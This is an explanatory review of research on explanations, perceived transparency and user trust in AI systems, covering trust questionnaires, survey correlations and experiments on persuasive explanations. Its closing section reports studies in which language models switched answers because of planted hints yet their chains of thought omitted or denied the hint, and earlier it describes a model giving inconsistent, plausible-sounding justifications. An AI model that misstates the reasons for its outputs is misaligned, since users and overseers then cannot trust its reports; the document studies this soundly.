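# Explanations and user trust in AI systems

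## What perceived transparency and trust mean and how they are measured

Explainable AI is research on how to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Users of most modern systems can see what goes in and what comes out, but very little of what happens in between. Researchers have built many kinds of explanation, and Scharowski (2024) observes in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the main aim for ordinary users has been to build trust. People who find a system transparent usually say that they trust it more. The implications of this are less clear, partly because researchers use both "transparency" and "trust" to mean several different things.

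A bank's AI system might recommend that a loan officer decline an application for $20,000. One version of the software shows the officer only the recommendation. Another also lists the applicant's existing debt and two late payments as the inputs that counted most. This list is an *explanation*, meaning information for the user about why the system gave its output. The explanation is *faithful* if those inputs really did produce the recommendation. After reading it, the officer may feel able to see and understand how the system reaches its outputs. This feeling is called *perceived transparency*.

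The score the officer gives the system on a trust questionnaire is *reported trust*. What the officer does with the recommendation (accept it, change it or reject it) is *reliance*. If the system is right about eight applications in ten, an officer whose confidence matches that record has *calibrated trust*, and one who thinks the system almost never errs has *over-trust*. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output, such as when an officer turns away a sound applicant on the system's advice.

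### Transparency as information, as faithfulness and as a feeling

Liao and Vaughan (2023) acknowledge in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that there is no generally agreed definition of transparency. Their working definition is about disclosing the information people need to understand a model appropriately. This includes documentation, published test results and explanations of single outputs. By this definition, the bank's software became more transparent as soon as its makers added the extra line.

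Explanations of single outputs come in a few main forms.

| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer might read |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Existing debt counted most, then the late payments. |
| Counterfactual | With $4,000 less debt, the system would have recommended approval. |
| Similar case | An earlier applicant with nearly the same income and debt defaulted. |
| Confidence score | Decline, 83% confident. |
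| Written reasons from a language model | This applicant already spends much of their income on repayments, so a further loan looks risky. |

The confidence score differs from the other kinds of help because it shows the loan officer how sure the system is but not why. Liao and Vaughan therefore treat it as a separate approach to transparency. Many user studies examine either kind of help, though, and a loan officer would probably not distinguish between them.

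Disclosed information can still misdescribe the model. A popular method called LIME, for example, trains a much simpler model to imitate the complicated model's outputs around a single case, then presents the simple model's reasons. But the simple model can reach the same recommendation in a different way. There is even less guarantee that a language model's written reasons are accurate, because the model can produce a plausible justification unconnected to the process behind its answer. Liao and Vaughan reproduce an exchange in which an early version of GPT-4 translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun, explaining that the masculine is usually the default. When the user asked which professions have a feminine default, the model included teacher in its list. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with a masculine noun and again gave the masculine default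 as its reason. This contradicted its earlier list, but most readers who saw either explanation alone would be satisfied with it.

Researchers have rarely tested faithfulness with users. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 21 comparative user studies from the second half of the 2010s and found only two that varied how closely the explanation followed the model.

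Perceived transparency is how transparent a technology seems to the user. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) state in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that their questionnaire cannot establish whether a technology is actually transparent. People may feel no lack of transparency while misunderstanding what a device is doing.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) shows that how predictable a system feels can differ from how well people predict it. In the experiment, 200 participants worked with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. The researchers varied whether the outputs came with explanations and how much randomness they contained, then measured how predictable the program felt to participants and how well they predicted it. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how accurately participants predicted it. Extra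 randomness made their predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable. Participants who rated the program as more predictable tended to predict it better, while those who reported more trust tended to predict it worse.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most common definition of trust in this literature comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation. In this definition, which Scharowski quotes, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The loan officer fits this definition well. The officer's goal is sound lending, the uncertainty is whether the applicant will repay, and the officer is vulnerable because they will have to answer for bad loans.

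Lee and See's definition of trust is the most common one listed in the supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, but only nine empirical studies used it. That is 11.25% of the sample, which implies a sample of 80. All the listed definitions together account for 24 studies, so most researchers apparently measured trust without defining it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Lee and See held that trust rests on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why people built it). On this theory, which is the standard one in the field, users' trust depends partly on their understanding of how the system works, so some association between perceived transparency and trust is to be expected.

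Reliance is behavior that trust makes more likely but does not determine. A bank officer who trusts the system may overrule it because the bank requires an independent judgment. Another may follow a system they distrust because they have sixty files waiting.

### How alike the questions are

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Scharowski cites an estimate that 89% of publications on human–AI interaction use them. The best known is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Typical items are "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, note in their entry *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the original paper doesn't define trust, and that Jian, Bisantz and Drury tested single words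 before turning them into statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) still judged the scale valid and reliable after testing it in two validation studies with AI applications, reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

None of Jian's twelve items concerns understanding; the nearest is "I am familiar with the system". Other trust scales do cover understanding or predictability. Moritz Körber's 19-item scale from 2019, which the database reproduces under *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has a group of items on both. A scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), designed specifically for explainable AI, also includes predictability. But predictability is also one of the three parts of a 26-item scale of perceived transparency, which Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues developed in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024).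 Its predictability items are hard to tell apart from those in the trust scales.

| From a trust scale | From a scale of perceived transparency or predictability |
|---|---|
| "It is difficult to identify what the system will do next." (Körber) | "It is difficult for me to tell what the robot will do next." (Angelopoulos and colleagues) |
| "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." (Hoffman) | "The robot's behavior is predictable." (Angelopoulos and colleagues) |
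| "I was able to understand why things happened." (Körber) | "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." (Schuff and colleagues) |

A person who agrees with a statement on the left will nearly always agree with the one beside it on the right, so part of the correlation between two such scales comes from people giving the same answer to the same question twice.

The same questionnaire items also appear under different labels. Hoffman's group has a separate seven-item scale for satisfaction with explanations, which opens with "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses the same seven statements to measure explainability. An earlier version of the scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), had an eighth item on whether the explanation helps the user judge when to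 trust the tool, so the satisfaction scale then also covered trust.

Some researchers count transparency as a component of trust or trustworthiness. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, which concerns large language models, includes transparency as one of eight dimensions. The initial item pool for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) covered five domains, one of which was transparency and verifiability. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), who studied HR managers using recruitment software, combined ratings of trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility and usefulness into a single index of subjective perception.

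Such overlap can produce a correlation even when the qualities being measured are unrelated. Suppose people rate eight unrelated qualities, and a researcher correlates one of the ratings with the average of all eight. If the ratings vary equally, the correlation will be 1/√8, or about 0.35. It is therefore worth checking which trust scale the researchers used before interpreting a link between transparency and trust. A high correlation with Jian's scale is more informative than the same correlation with Körber's full set of items.

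### Reading a correlation of 0.62

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. To compute it, a researcher converts each person's two scores into standard deviations from the average, multiplies them, and averages the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

A figure of about 0.62 is sometimes cited for the relationship between perceived transparency and trust. It may come from *AI-Transparency and Algorithmic Trust in Smart LMS Adoption*, a survey about learning-management software with 276 valid responses, which reported a coefficient of 0.626 between the transparency of AI decisions and trust in them. The survey used a structural model, a set of linked regressions, whose coefficients can differ from plain correlations. The discussion below treats 0.62 as a plain correlation (*r*).

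A correlation of 0.62 between perceived transparency and trust is strong by the standards of questionnaire research, and it means the two measures share 38% of their variance (0.62 squared). If both scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who rate a system above average for transparency will also be above average in trust. Knowing someone's transparency rating reduces the typical error in guessing their trust rating by only about a fifth.

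The correlation *r* does not show whether either measure influences the other, or in which direction. Some of the correlation may also come from common-method bias, which arises when the same people rate both on the same questionnaire at the same time.

A single correlation can also hide differences between groups. A *moderator* is a variable that makes a relationship stronger or weaker. If perceived transparency correlated with trust at 0.75 among loan officers new to AI and at 0.40 among officers who had studied it, knowledge of AI would be a moderator, and the correlation for all the officers combined would not be accurate for either group.

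A *mediator* is a step through which one thing affects another. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated their understanding of an AI system and their trust in it, with and without explanations written by a language model. Both ratings were higher with explanations, and trust rose by 0.68 of a point for each additional point of perceived understanding. If an explanation raises perceived understanding by half a point, its indirect effect on trust is 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.34 of a point. Any remaining change in trust is the direct effect. The mediator here is *perceived* understanding, so the result would be the same if the participants had misunderstood the system.

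### Trust stated and trust shown

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, thinks the field relies too heavily on ratings. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), he distinguishes *perceived trust*, which people report on a scale, from *demonstrated trust*, which they show by relying on a machine when something is at stake. He also argues that trust should fall when a model is poor, so a higher rating is not necessarily a success.

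To demonstrate trust, an experiment must give participants a task with a measurable outcome, a real choice about whether to use the machine, and a known penalty for choosing badly. To test an explanation method, the researchers must also vary how good the machine is. One design that Miller recommends could be applied to loans. Loan officers would practice with two systems, one of which the researchers have secretly made worse, and see explanations from both. They would then assign each new application to one of the systems without seeing either recommendation. If the explanations help, the officers should assign more applications to the better system. In another version, each officer works with only one system and chooses between its judgment and their own.

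Hiding the recommendation helps distinguish trust from agreement. An officer who sees "decline" and agrees may have reached the same view independently, so their agreement can be mistaken for trust. An officer who hands over the file without seeing the recommendation has accepted the risk of relying on the system.

Scharowski would not call a count of people's choices a measure of trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so a researcher who only counts choices has measured reliance. The disagreement with Miller is mostly about words, because Miller wants both ratings and choices collected wherever possible. But the wording matters in practice, since two studies of "trust" can reach opposite results when one team collected ratings and the other counted how often people followed the system's advice.

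## The view that transparency builds trust

Much of the work on explanations for ordinary users is based on the idea that people trust an AI system more when they can see how it works. *How GAI Shapes Travelers' Booking Decisions*, a paper on hotel reviews written by generative AI, states that perceived transparency "directly determines" users' trust in the content. Other supporters say that transparency builds trust by improving users' understanding. In an article from Penn State, a researcher named Sun says, "Higher transparency gives people more understanding of the system, leading to higher trust." Sun's participants wanted to know a system's reasoning even when they received far more top picks than they had expected.

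### Why understanding might lead to trust

Lee and See's definition ties trust to uncertainty, so anything that reduces uncertainty might affect trust. The loan officer is uncertain about both the applicant and the software, and an explanation can reduce the uncertainty about the software. If the officer reads that existing debt and late payments counted most, they can stop worrying that the system reacted mainly to a mistyped postal code. *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* applies this argument to workplaces, where knowing an AI system's reasons can make employees less uncertain about its decisions. The paper also cites conflicting earlier results, including one team's finding that transparency did not raise trust in a system that recommended artworks.

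Explanations may also help users predict a system. After reading fifty of them, the officer might notice that the software weighs late payments heavily and expect it to reject the next applicant who has one. They might also predict its errors, such as rejecting someone whose late payment was the bank's own mistake. Researchers call a person's picture of how a system works a *mental model*. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, argues that such a model lets users anticipate a system's behavior and evaluate its outputs. But in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, explanations made no difference to how well participants predicted the program.

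Explanations may also build trust by showing users how competent a system is. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust* proposes that detailed information about an AI system's decisions will show employees how well the system performs. This would build trust only if the system performs well, which supporters of the view don't necessarily deny. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* predicted and found a rise in trust, but it also notes that explanations can reduce trust by exposing a model's dependence on spurious patterns.

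The last argument is that transparency shows good faith. Park and Young Yoon (2025), in *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms*, want trust in AI to depend more on knowledge and less on a company's reputation. They also treat transparency as a signal that the organization is willing to answer for what its system does. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, tested a similar idea by giving people descriptions of AI companies that varied in benevolence, standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. Transparency and benevolence affected trust most.

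An explanation could raise trust in this way even if nobody read it, because users would be responding to the company's willingness to explain. But that willingness is evidence of trustworthiness only if untrustworthy companies find it harder to provide explanations. A lender with a poor system might well avoid publishing its error rates, but it could easily add a sentence of plausible reasons to every recommendation.

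Many professionals say they need to understand a system to trust it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in emergency and intensive care, and 79% said that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 287 dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and other health stakeholders in Romania, and 87.8% said they would not trust a recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. These answers show what people believe about their own trust, or what they think they ought to require. People may be more lenient when they have a useful tool in front of them.

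### Shin's model

Researchers were testing this view on users before the current generation of language models. *Trust in AutoML* (2020) studied software that builds machine-learning models automatically. The researchers added two features to its interface, a view of the input data and an account of how the software had transformed that data. Adding either feature raised participants' ratings of both trust and understandability, though the researchers couldn't tell which helped more.

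*The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) proposed a model of how transparency builds trust that later surveys still draw on. Its setting was a service that recommends news articles and tells users why. The model separates *explainability* (whether the system gives reasons) from *causability* (how well users can understand those reasons). Causability comes first because it determines which properties of an explanation matter, and explainability then contributes to trust. On this account, a correct chart that users can't understand does little for trust. Shin also expected causability to help users judge the quality of explanations, in addition to increasing their trust.

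The order of the steps is debatable. In Rehman's more recent model, explainability comes first and understanding follows from it. Both orders are plausible, and a survey taken at a single time can't show which is correct.

### Rehman's survey

The origin of the 0.62 figure is uncertain, so surveys with known methods are a better guide to the size of the link. Rehman's survey is among the most detailed. In May and June 2026, 342 people in South Korea completed an online questionnaire about an AI system they had used. Each person chose the system, such as a chatbot or a recommendation engine, and kept it in mind throughout. Of the respondents, 68% were between 20 and 30, and three-quarters used AI frequently or very frequently.

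Rehman measured each perception with three statements, which respondents rated from 1 to 5. Explainability meant that the system gives clear reasons for its outputs, and algorithmic transparency meant that its logic and decision criteria are visible. Understanding meant how well respondents felt they understood the system.

| What respondents rated | Correlation with trust | Variance shared with trust | Correlation with trust, holding perceived accuracy constant |
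|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | 0.485 | 24% | 0.20 |
| Explainability | 0.527 | 28% | 0.27 |
| Understanding | 0.582 | 34% | 0.47 |
| Perceived accuracy | 0.645 | 42% | n/a |

The first column of figures comes from Rehman, and the other two are calculated from the published correlations using standard formulas. The last column estimates how strongly each perception would correlate with trust among people who thought their systems equally accurate. In that group, perceived transparency would correlate much more weakly with trust, but understanding would still correlate with it at 0.47.

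This pattern fits the sequence that supporters propose. If visible logic matters mainly because it helps people feel that they understand a system, trust should be linked more closely to that feeling than to visible logic itself, and it is. But trust is linked even more closely to perceived accuracy, so respondents seem to have cared more about whether the system gets things right than about whether they could follow it.

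In Rehman's structural model, a rise of one standard deviation in explainability goes with a rise of 0.349 standard deviations in understanding, and a rise of one standard deviation in understanding goes with a rise of 0.388 standard deviations in trust. The link between explainability and understanding was stronger for people who rated their own AI literacy highly. Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.135, so a respondent who found their system two standard deviations more explainable than average would, through greater understanding, be only about a quarter of a standard deviation more trusting. The corresponding path from perceived accuracy to trust is 0.492.

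The model also contains a coefficient of 0.631, which is close to 0.62 but does not involve transparency. It describes the path from trust to *self-assessed calibration*, people's belief that their trust matches how well the system performs. Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed, and points out that people who trust a system too much may feel just as sure that their trust is appropriate.

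The survey's design could have raised the correlations. Every statement was worded positively, so anyone who tends to agree with statements would score high on everything. A statistical check for common-method bias found no serious problem, but Rehman does not rule it out. Respondents' ratings of their own AI literacy, which describe the person rather than the system, correlated with trust at 0.467, almost as highly as algorithmic transparency did. Perhaps people who know more about AI choose better systems, or perhaps AI enthusiasts rate both the system and themselves highly.

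Another difficulty is that Rehman let people choose which system to rate and did not record their choices. Suppose half of them rated a chatbot that shows its reasoning and is usually right, while the other half rated a video recommender that doesn't show its reasoning and is often wrong. Transparency and trust would then correlate across the whole sample even if nobody's trust depended on transparency. People could also feel that they understand a system because they already trust it.

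### Other recent surveys

Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, avoided part of this difficulty by asking about one kind of tool. They surveyed 312 people in China who had used generative AI for software development in the previous six months but were not professional developers. Trust correlated with perceived explainability at 0.492 and with perceived reliability at 0.662.

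Gong and Gong argue that explainability is linked to trust because it makes an agent seem more reliable. Their correlations support this, since the correlation between explainability and trust would be only about 0.13 among people who thought their agents equally reliable. That figure may be somewhat too low because holding reliability constant also removes part of trust. One of the three statements used to measure trust was "I believe the agent is reliable when processing my tasks".

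The survey also gives some reason to think that the link isn't due only to a habit of choosing high numbers. Gong and Gong estimated that the shared method of measurement accounted for a large share of the variance in answers, between 24% and 37%. Yet explainability hardly correlated with how well the agent followed the user's intentions (0.10) or how much control the user felt they had (−0.04). A general tendency to agree would have raised these correlations too. Common-method bias probably accounts for some of the 0.492, but is unlikely to account for most of it.

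Specialists who use AI in their work show a similar correlation. For *ROECSG report*, Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 people who work in radiation oncology, mainly physicians and medical physicists. Most of those who used AI used it to outline organs on scans. Respondents' trust in AI correlated with their understanding of it (0.51), how clear its intended use was (0.54), and the time it saved (0.57).

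Sohn and colleagues conclude that trust comes from practical benefit and not from technical understanding, but their data give little support for this. The three correlations are too close to distinguish with a sample of 80, as the team's own test also showed. If trust came from experiencing the benefits, one would also expect AI users to trust AI more than non-users. They did not, although there were only 12 non-users. The survey gives little support to the transparency view either, because respondents rated their understanding of how AI is developed, and a physicist could understand this well and still find a particular product opaque.

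The result closest to 0.62 in the recent surveys is a correlation of 0.63 in Fouda and Medhat's *Social and familial implications of algorithmic conflict management in hybrid work environments* (2026). They surveyed 420 people in the United Arab Emirates about AI systems used at work, in schools and at home. But their trust scale measured trust in the organization, with statements such as "I believe my employer will act ethically with regard to AI". Only 45% of respondents gave their role as employee, and the rest were parents, guardians or other family members. At most, the figure supports the argument about good faith.

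*Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees' Trust* reports a lower correlation between perceived transparency and trust, 0.382 across all 235 employees in an experiment in China. Each employee read about an AI system that assigned tasks to a team at a car company. One version of the text included the system's reasons and process, and the other left them out. Employees who read the fuller version rated the system about half a point more transparent on a seven-point scale, but they did not trust it significantly more. The two ratings can therefore be correlated even when disclosure has no clear overall effect on trust.

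| Source | What people rated alongside trust | Respondents | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust* | Transparency of a fictional system | 235 | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Rehman | Algorithmic transparency of a system they used | 342 | 0.49 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| Gong and Gong | Explainability of AI development tools | 312 | 0.49 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
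| Sohn and colleagues | Own understanding of AI | 80 | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.66 |
| Fouda and Medhat | Transparency of AI (trust in the employer's use of it) | 420 | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.68 |

The intervals are approximate and account only for chance variation in who answered, not for biased samples or overlapping questions. Still, about 0.5 seems a better single estimate than 0.62 for the correlation between perceived transparency and trust in an AI system in these surveys. A correlation of 0.5 means the two share 25% of their variance, compared with 38% at 0.62.

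*Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* can't contribute a figure, because its researchers combined trust and transparency in a single scale.

### How much trust people report

Average trust is often near the middle of the scale. Researchers use scales of different lengths, so the last column below shows each average rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible answer and 100 is the highest.

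| System | Source | Scale | Mean trust | Position from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in radiation oncology | Sohn and colleagues | 1 to 6 | 3.55 | 51 |
| Generative AI for software development | Gong and Gong | 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 53 |
| Simulated loan system, no explanation | *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* | 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 50 |
| Simulated loan system, interactive explanations | *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* | 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 80 |

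Whether an average of 3.55 out of 6 is a sensible level of trust depends on how good the systems are. Imagine two hospitals whose staff both give their outlining software that average score. The outlines are right 98% of the time at the first hospital and 60% of the time at the second. Probably either the staff at the first trust their software too little or those at the second trust theirs too much, but we can't tell which from the questionnaire.

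Even with the accuracy figures, comparing them with the trust ratings would be difficult, because nobody knows what accuracy a rating of 3.55 corresponds to. The middle of a trust scale does not mean "right half the time". To check calibration, a researcher could instead ask staff how many outlines in a hundred they expect to be right, then count how many are.

Individual ratings can also differ widely from the average. In the radiation oncology survey the standard deviation was 1.02, so if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of respondents gave ratings below 2.5 or above 4.6. Some may have trusted AI too little and others too much. Each respondent also gave AI a single rating, although it has several uses, from outlining organs to predicting patient outcomes, and may well be better at some than others.

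Clinicians do make such distinctions when a questionnaire includes them. Of the clinicians Darla and colleagues surveyed, 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% would for critically ill patients in intensive care. This looks like good judgment if the recommendations are less accurate for sicker patients. If they are equally accurate for both, demanding more certainty may still be reasonable when a mistake could kill someone, but the lower trust would then reflect the stakes rather than the system's accuracy.

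The same applies to changes in trust, such as the rise from 2.98 to 4.22 in the loan simulation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) includes some evidence for checking such a rise. Its participants used AI to help mark brief arousals in sleep recordings, and their average trust was 7.3 for a version without explanations and 8.8 for one with them. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than themselves. The researchers also compared what participants wrote with how well they had scored the recordings, and concluded that at least one person's trust was misplaced, which the averages alone would not have shown.

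## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the model is right

Some researchers think that explanations raise trust even when they give users no evidence about whether the system is right. On this view, people treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that explanations sometimes make people defer more because they make outputs look more authoritative. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) applies the argument to language models. It calls their accounts of their own answers "exoplanations", to distinguish them from real explanations, and warns that a bold one can give users false confidence in an invented statement. It considers presenting exoplanations as explanations a dark pattern, meaning a design that misleads users.

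Others have begun to question the goal of raising trust. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) observes that research on visual explanations has explicitly aimed to increase trust, and argues that designers should also support skepticism.

A convincing explanation is evidence that a recommendation is right only if the system gives convincing explanations more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the bank's software is right about 80% of applications and gives a convincing reason for 90% of its right recommendations. If it also gives a convincing reason for 90% of its wrong ones, then after a loan officer reads a convincing reason, the chance that the recommendation is right is still 80%. If it could do so for only 45% of its wrong ones, a convincing reason would raise that chance to about 89%. People who hold this view suspect that many AI systems can justify their wrong outputs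 about as well as their right ones.

### Why reasons are convincing

Psychologists studied a similar effect long before explainable AI. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after they had to explain why it might be, or imagine that it was. Koehler argues that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. He argues that this changes which evidence they look for and how they weigh it, so they neglect the alternatives. A loan officer who tries to explain why an applicant might default will notice the late payments and may overlook the steady job.

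In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), Gallée, Lisson and colleagues connect this kind of effect to their own finding that six radiologists tended to become more confident in a model's wrong predictions when they were given more explanation.

Users of AI mostly read explanations rather than produce them. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) tested whether reading an explanation is enough to make people more confident in a claim. They gave 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines, and about half of the participants also read an explanation of each claim. Average confidence in the claims was 59% without explanations and 70% with them.

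In a second experiment, with 52 people, a character in a dialogue made the claims, and participants also rated how reliable that character was. Explanations raised confidence in the claims from 51% to 62% and the character's perceived reliability from 45% to 58%. Tešić and Hahn estimate that about 90% of the effect on confidence came from the increase in perceived reliability. Participants seem to have thought better of the character for giving reasons, and believed the claims more as a result. The two ratings correlated at 0.7, so people might have copied one into the other, but a third experiment designed to check this had the same result.

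It can be quite reasonable to respond this way. Other people had rated these explanations as good, and a person who can explain a claim well often does know more about it. Someone who is guessing usually struggles to give a detailed and coherent account. A language model can give one for almost any answer, so a good explanation is a much less useful cue when it comes from a model.

A stricter test uses *placebic* explanations, which have the form of reasons but contain no information, such as "We recommend declining this application because our analysis supports declining it." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which placebic explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. But in another experiment it describes, they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

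### The "Trust Junk" experiment

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate but unhelpful information raises trust in a bad model. They took the term *trust junk* from Wall and colleagues, who used it for visual material that has no meaningful connection to a model but makes people trust the model more.

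Their model predicts whether law candidates will pass the bar exam. The data cover about 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997 and include their academic records, but the model uses only race and gender. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Because nearly everyone in the data passed, it is right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

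The final sample was 83 people, recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. Each person reviewed eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each one, and judged whether the candidate would pass.

- The basic group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note on who had developed the system, including the name of a prestigious university.
- The accuracy group (27 people) also saw statistics on how accurate the model was.
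- The everything group (28 people) saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

Participants then used scales adapted from Hoffman's group to rate their trust in the model and their satisfaction with the explanation. They also rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Shown less | Shown everything | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
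|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 16.8 (basic group) | 25.3 | 8.5 (2.9 to 14.1) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (other two groups) | 34.2 | 7.8 (3.7 to 11.9) |
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (other two groups) | 82.6% | 13 points (6 to 20) |
| Fairness with respect to race | 3.9 (basic group) | 4.8 | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) |

The intervals come from the published means and test statistics. Correll and colleagues don't state the range of the trust scale, so it is unclear whether 25.3 is high. The difference in trust is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large, but with groups this small the true figure could be much lower or higher. The accuracy group's average of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either of the others. People who saw everything also wrongly followed the model more often (89.3% against 75.3%). Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics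 did not differ significantly between the groups.

Participants' one real clue was that the profiles included race and gender, so they could have noticed who was expected to fail by comparing the predictions. In the basic group, 12 of the 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, and 8 thought that important information was missing. Both complaints were less common in the groups that saw more information. Only three people in the experiment partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody identified it fully.

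The extra material would not have helped participants. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the model at once. The profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results, not the model's predictions for them, which hid that the model would have failed every Black man. Participants also didn't learn that predicting a pass for everyone would be more accurate, so the model's 93.7% accuracy looked impressive.

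The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant detail can raise trust in a bad model, but it doesn't show why. The detail may have seemed like a sign of competence, distracted people from race and gender, or suggested plausible stories about grades. The experiment also had no fair model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the same detail would have raised trust in a good model by more.

An older experiment, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), had a very different result. It compared classifiers that identified offensive texts with 97%, 76% and 3% accuracy. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of them. They lowered trust in the best classifier, and random explanations lowered trust in the middle one. People did not trust the worst one, whatever explanation it came with.

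The tasks may account for much of this difference. Most people can judge whether a text is offensive, but few can tell from a profile whether someone passed a bar exam in the 1990s. Explanations are probably most persuasive when users can't check the output.

### Written reasons that leave out the cause

The material in the "Trust Junk" experiment was true, but a language model's written reasons may not be, as with GPT-4's Portuguese translations. The model produces text piece by piece, fitting each piece to the text before it. If the bank's software has already written "decline", the reasons that follow only need to sound like a lender's reasons for declining, whatever led to the recommendation.

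Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can shape the answer, but so can parts of the prompt that it doesn't mention. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models prompts with added features that favored a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

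Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on two models trained for step-by-step reasoning. When a planted hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a hint influenced a reasoning model's answer, but the model wrote that the question contained no hints.

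Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, released up to early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another was a claim that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer, and in 30.3% of those the chain of thought did not acknowledge the hint. That share ranged from about 10% to 60% depending on the model. Of the six hints, the one about an earlier conversation went unacknowledged most often, in 64.5% of switches.

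These rates depend heavily on the method. Judging the same texts a second way gave an overall omission rate of 17.4%. DeepSeek-R1 also acknowledged hints nearly twice as often as it did in Chen's test, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. The experiments show that omission is common, but they don't provide a rate for ordinary use, where nobody plants hints.

Users who read only the final answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched 10,506 hint-driven responses for words associated with the hint. In 55.4% of them, the words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. About two-thirds of the answers therefore gave the user no sign of the hint. Keyword searches miss paraphrases and can count a word like "source" when it has nothing to do with the hint, but these errors alone can't explain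 the large differences between models. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, while Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned the hint in both its chain of thought and its answer.

An omission doesn't make everything else in the text false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests one way this could happen. The hint could act as a subtle bias that builds up during the reasoning, and the stated steps would still have contributed to the answer.

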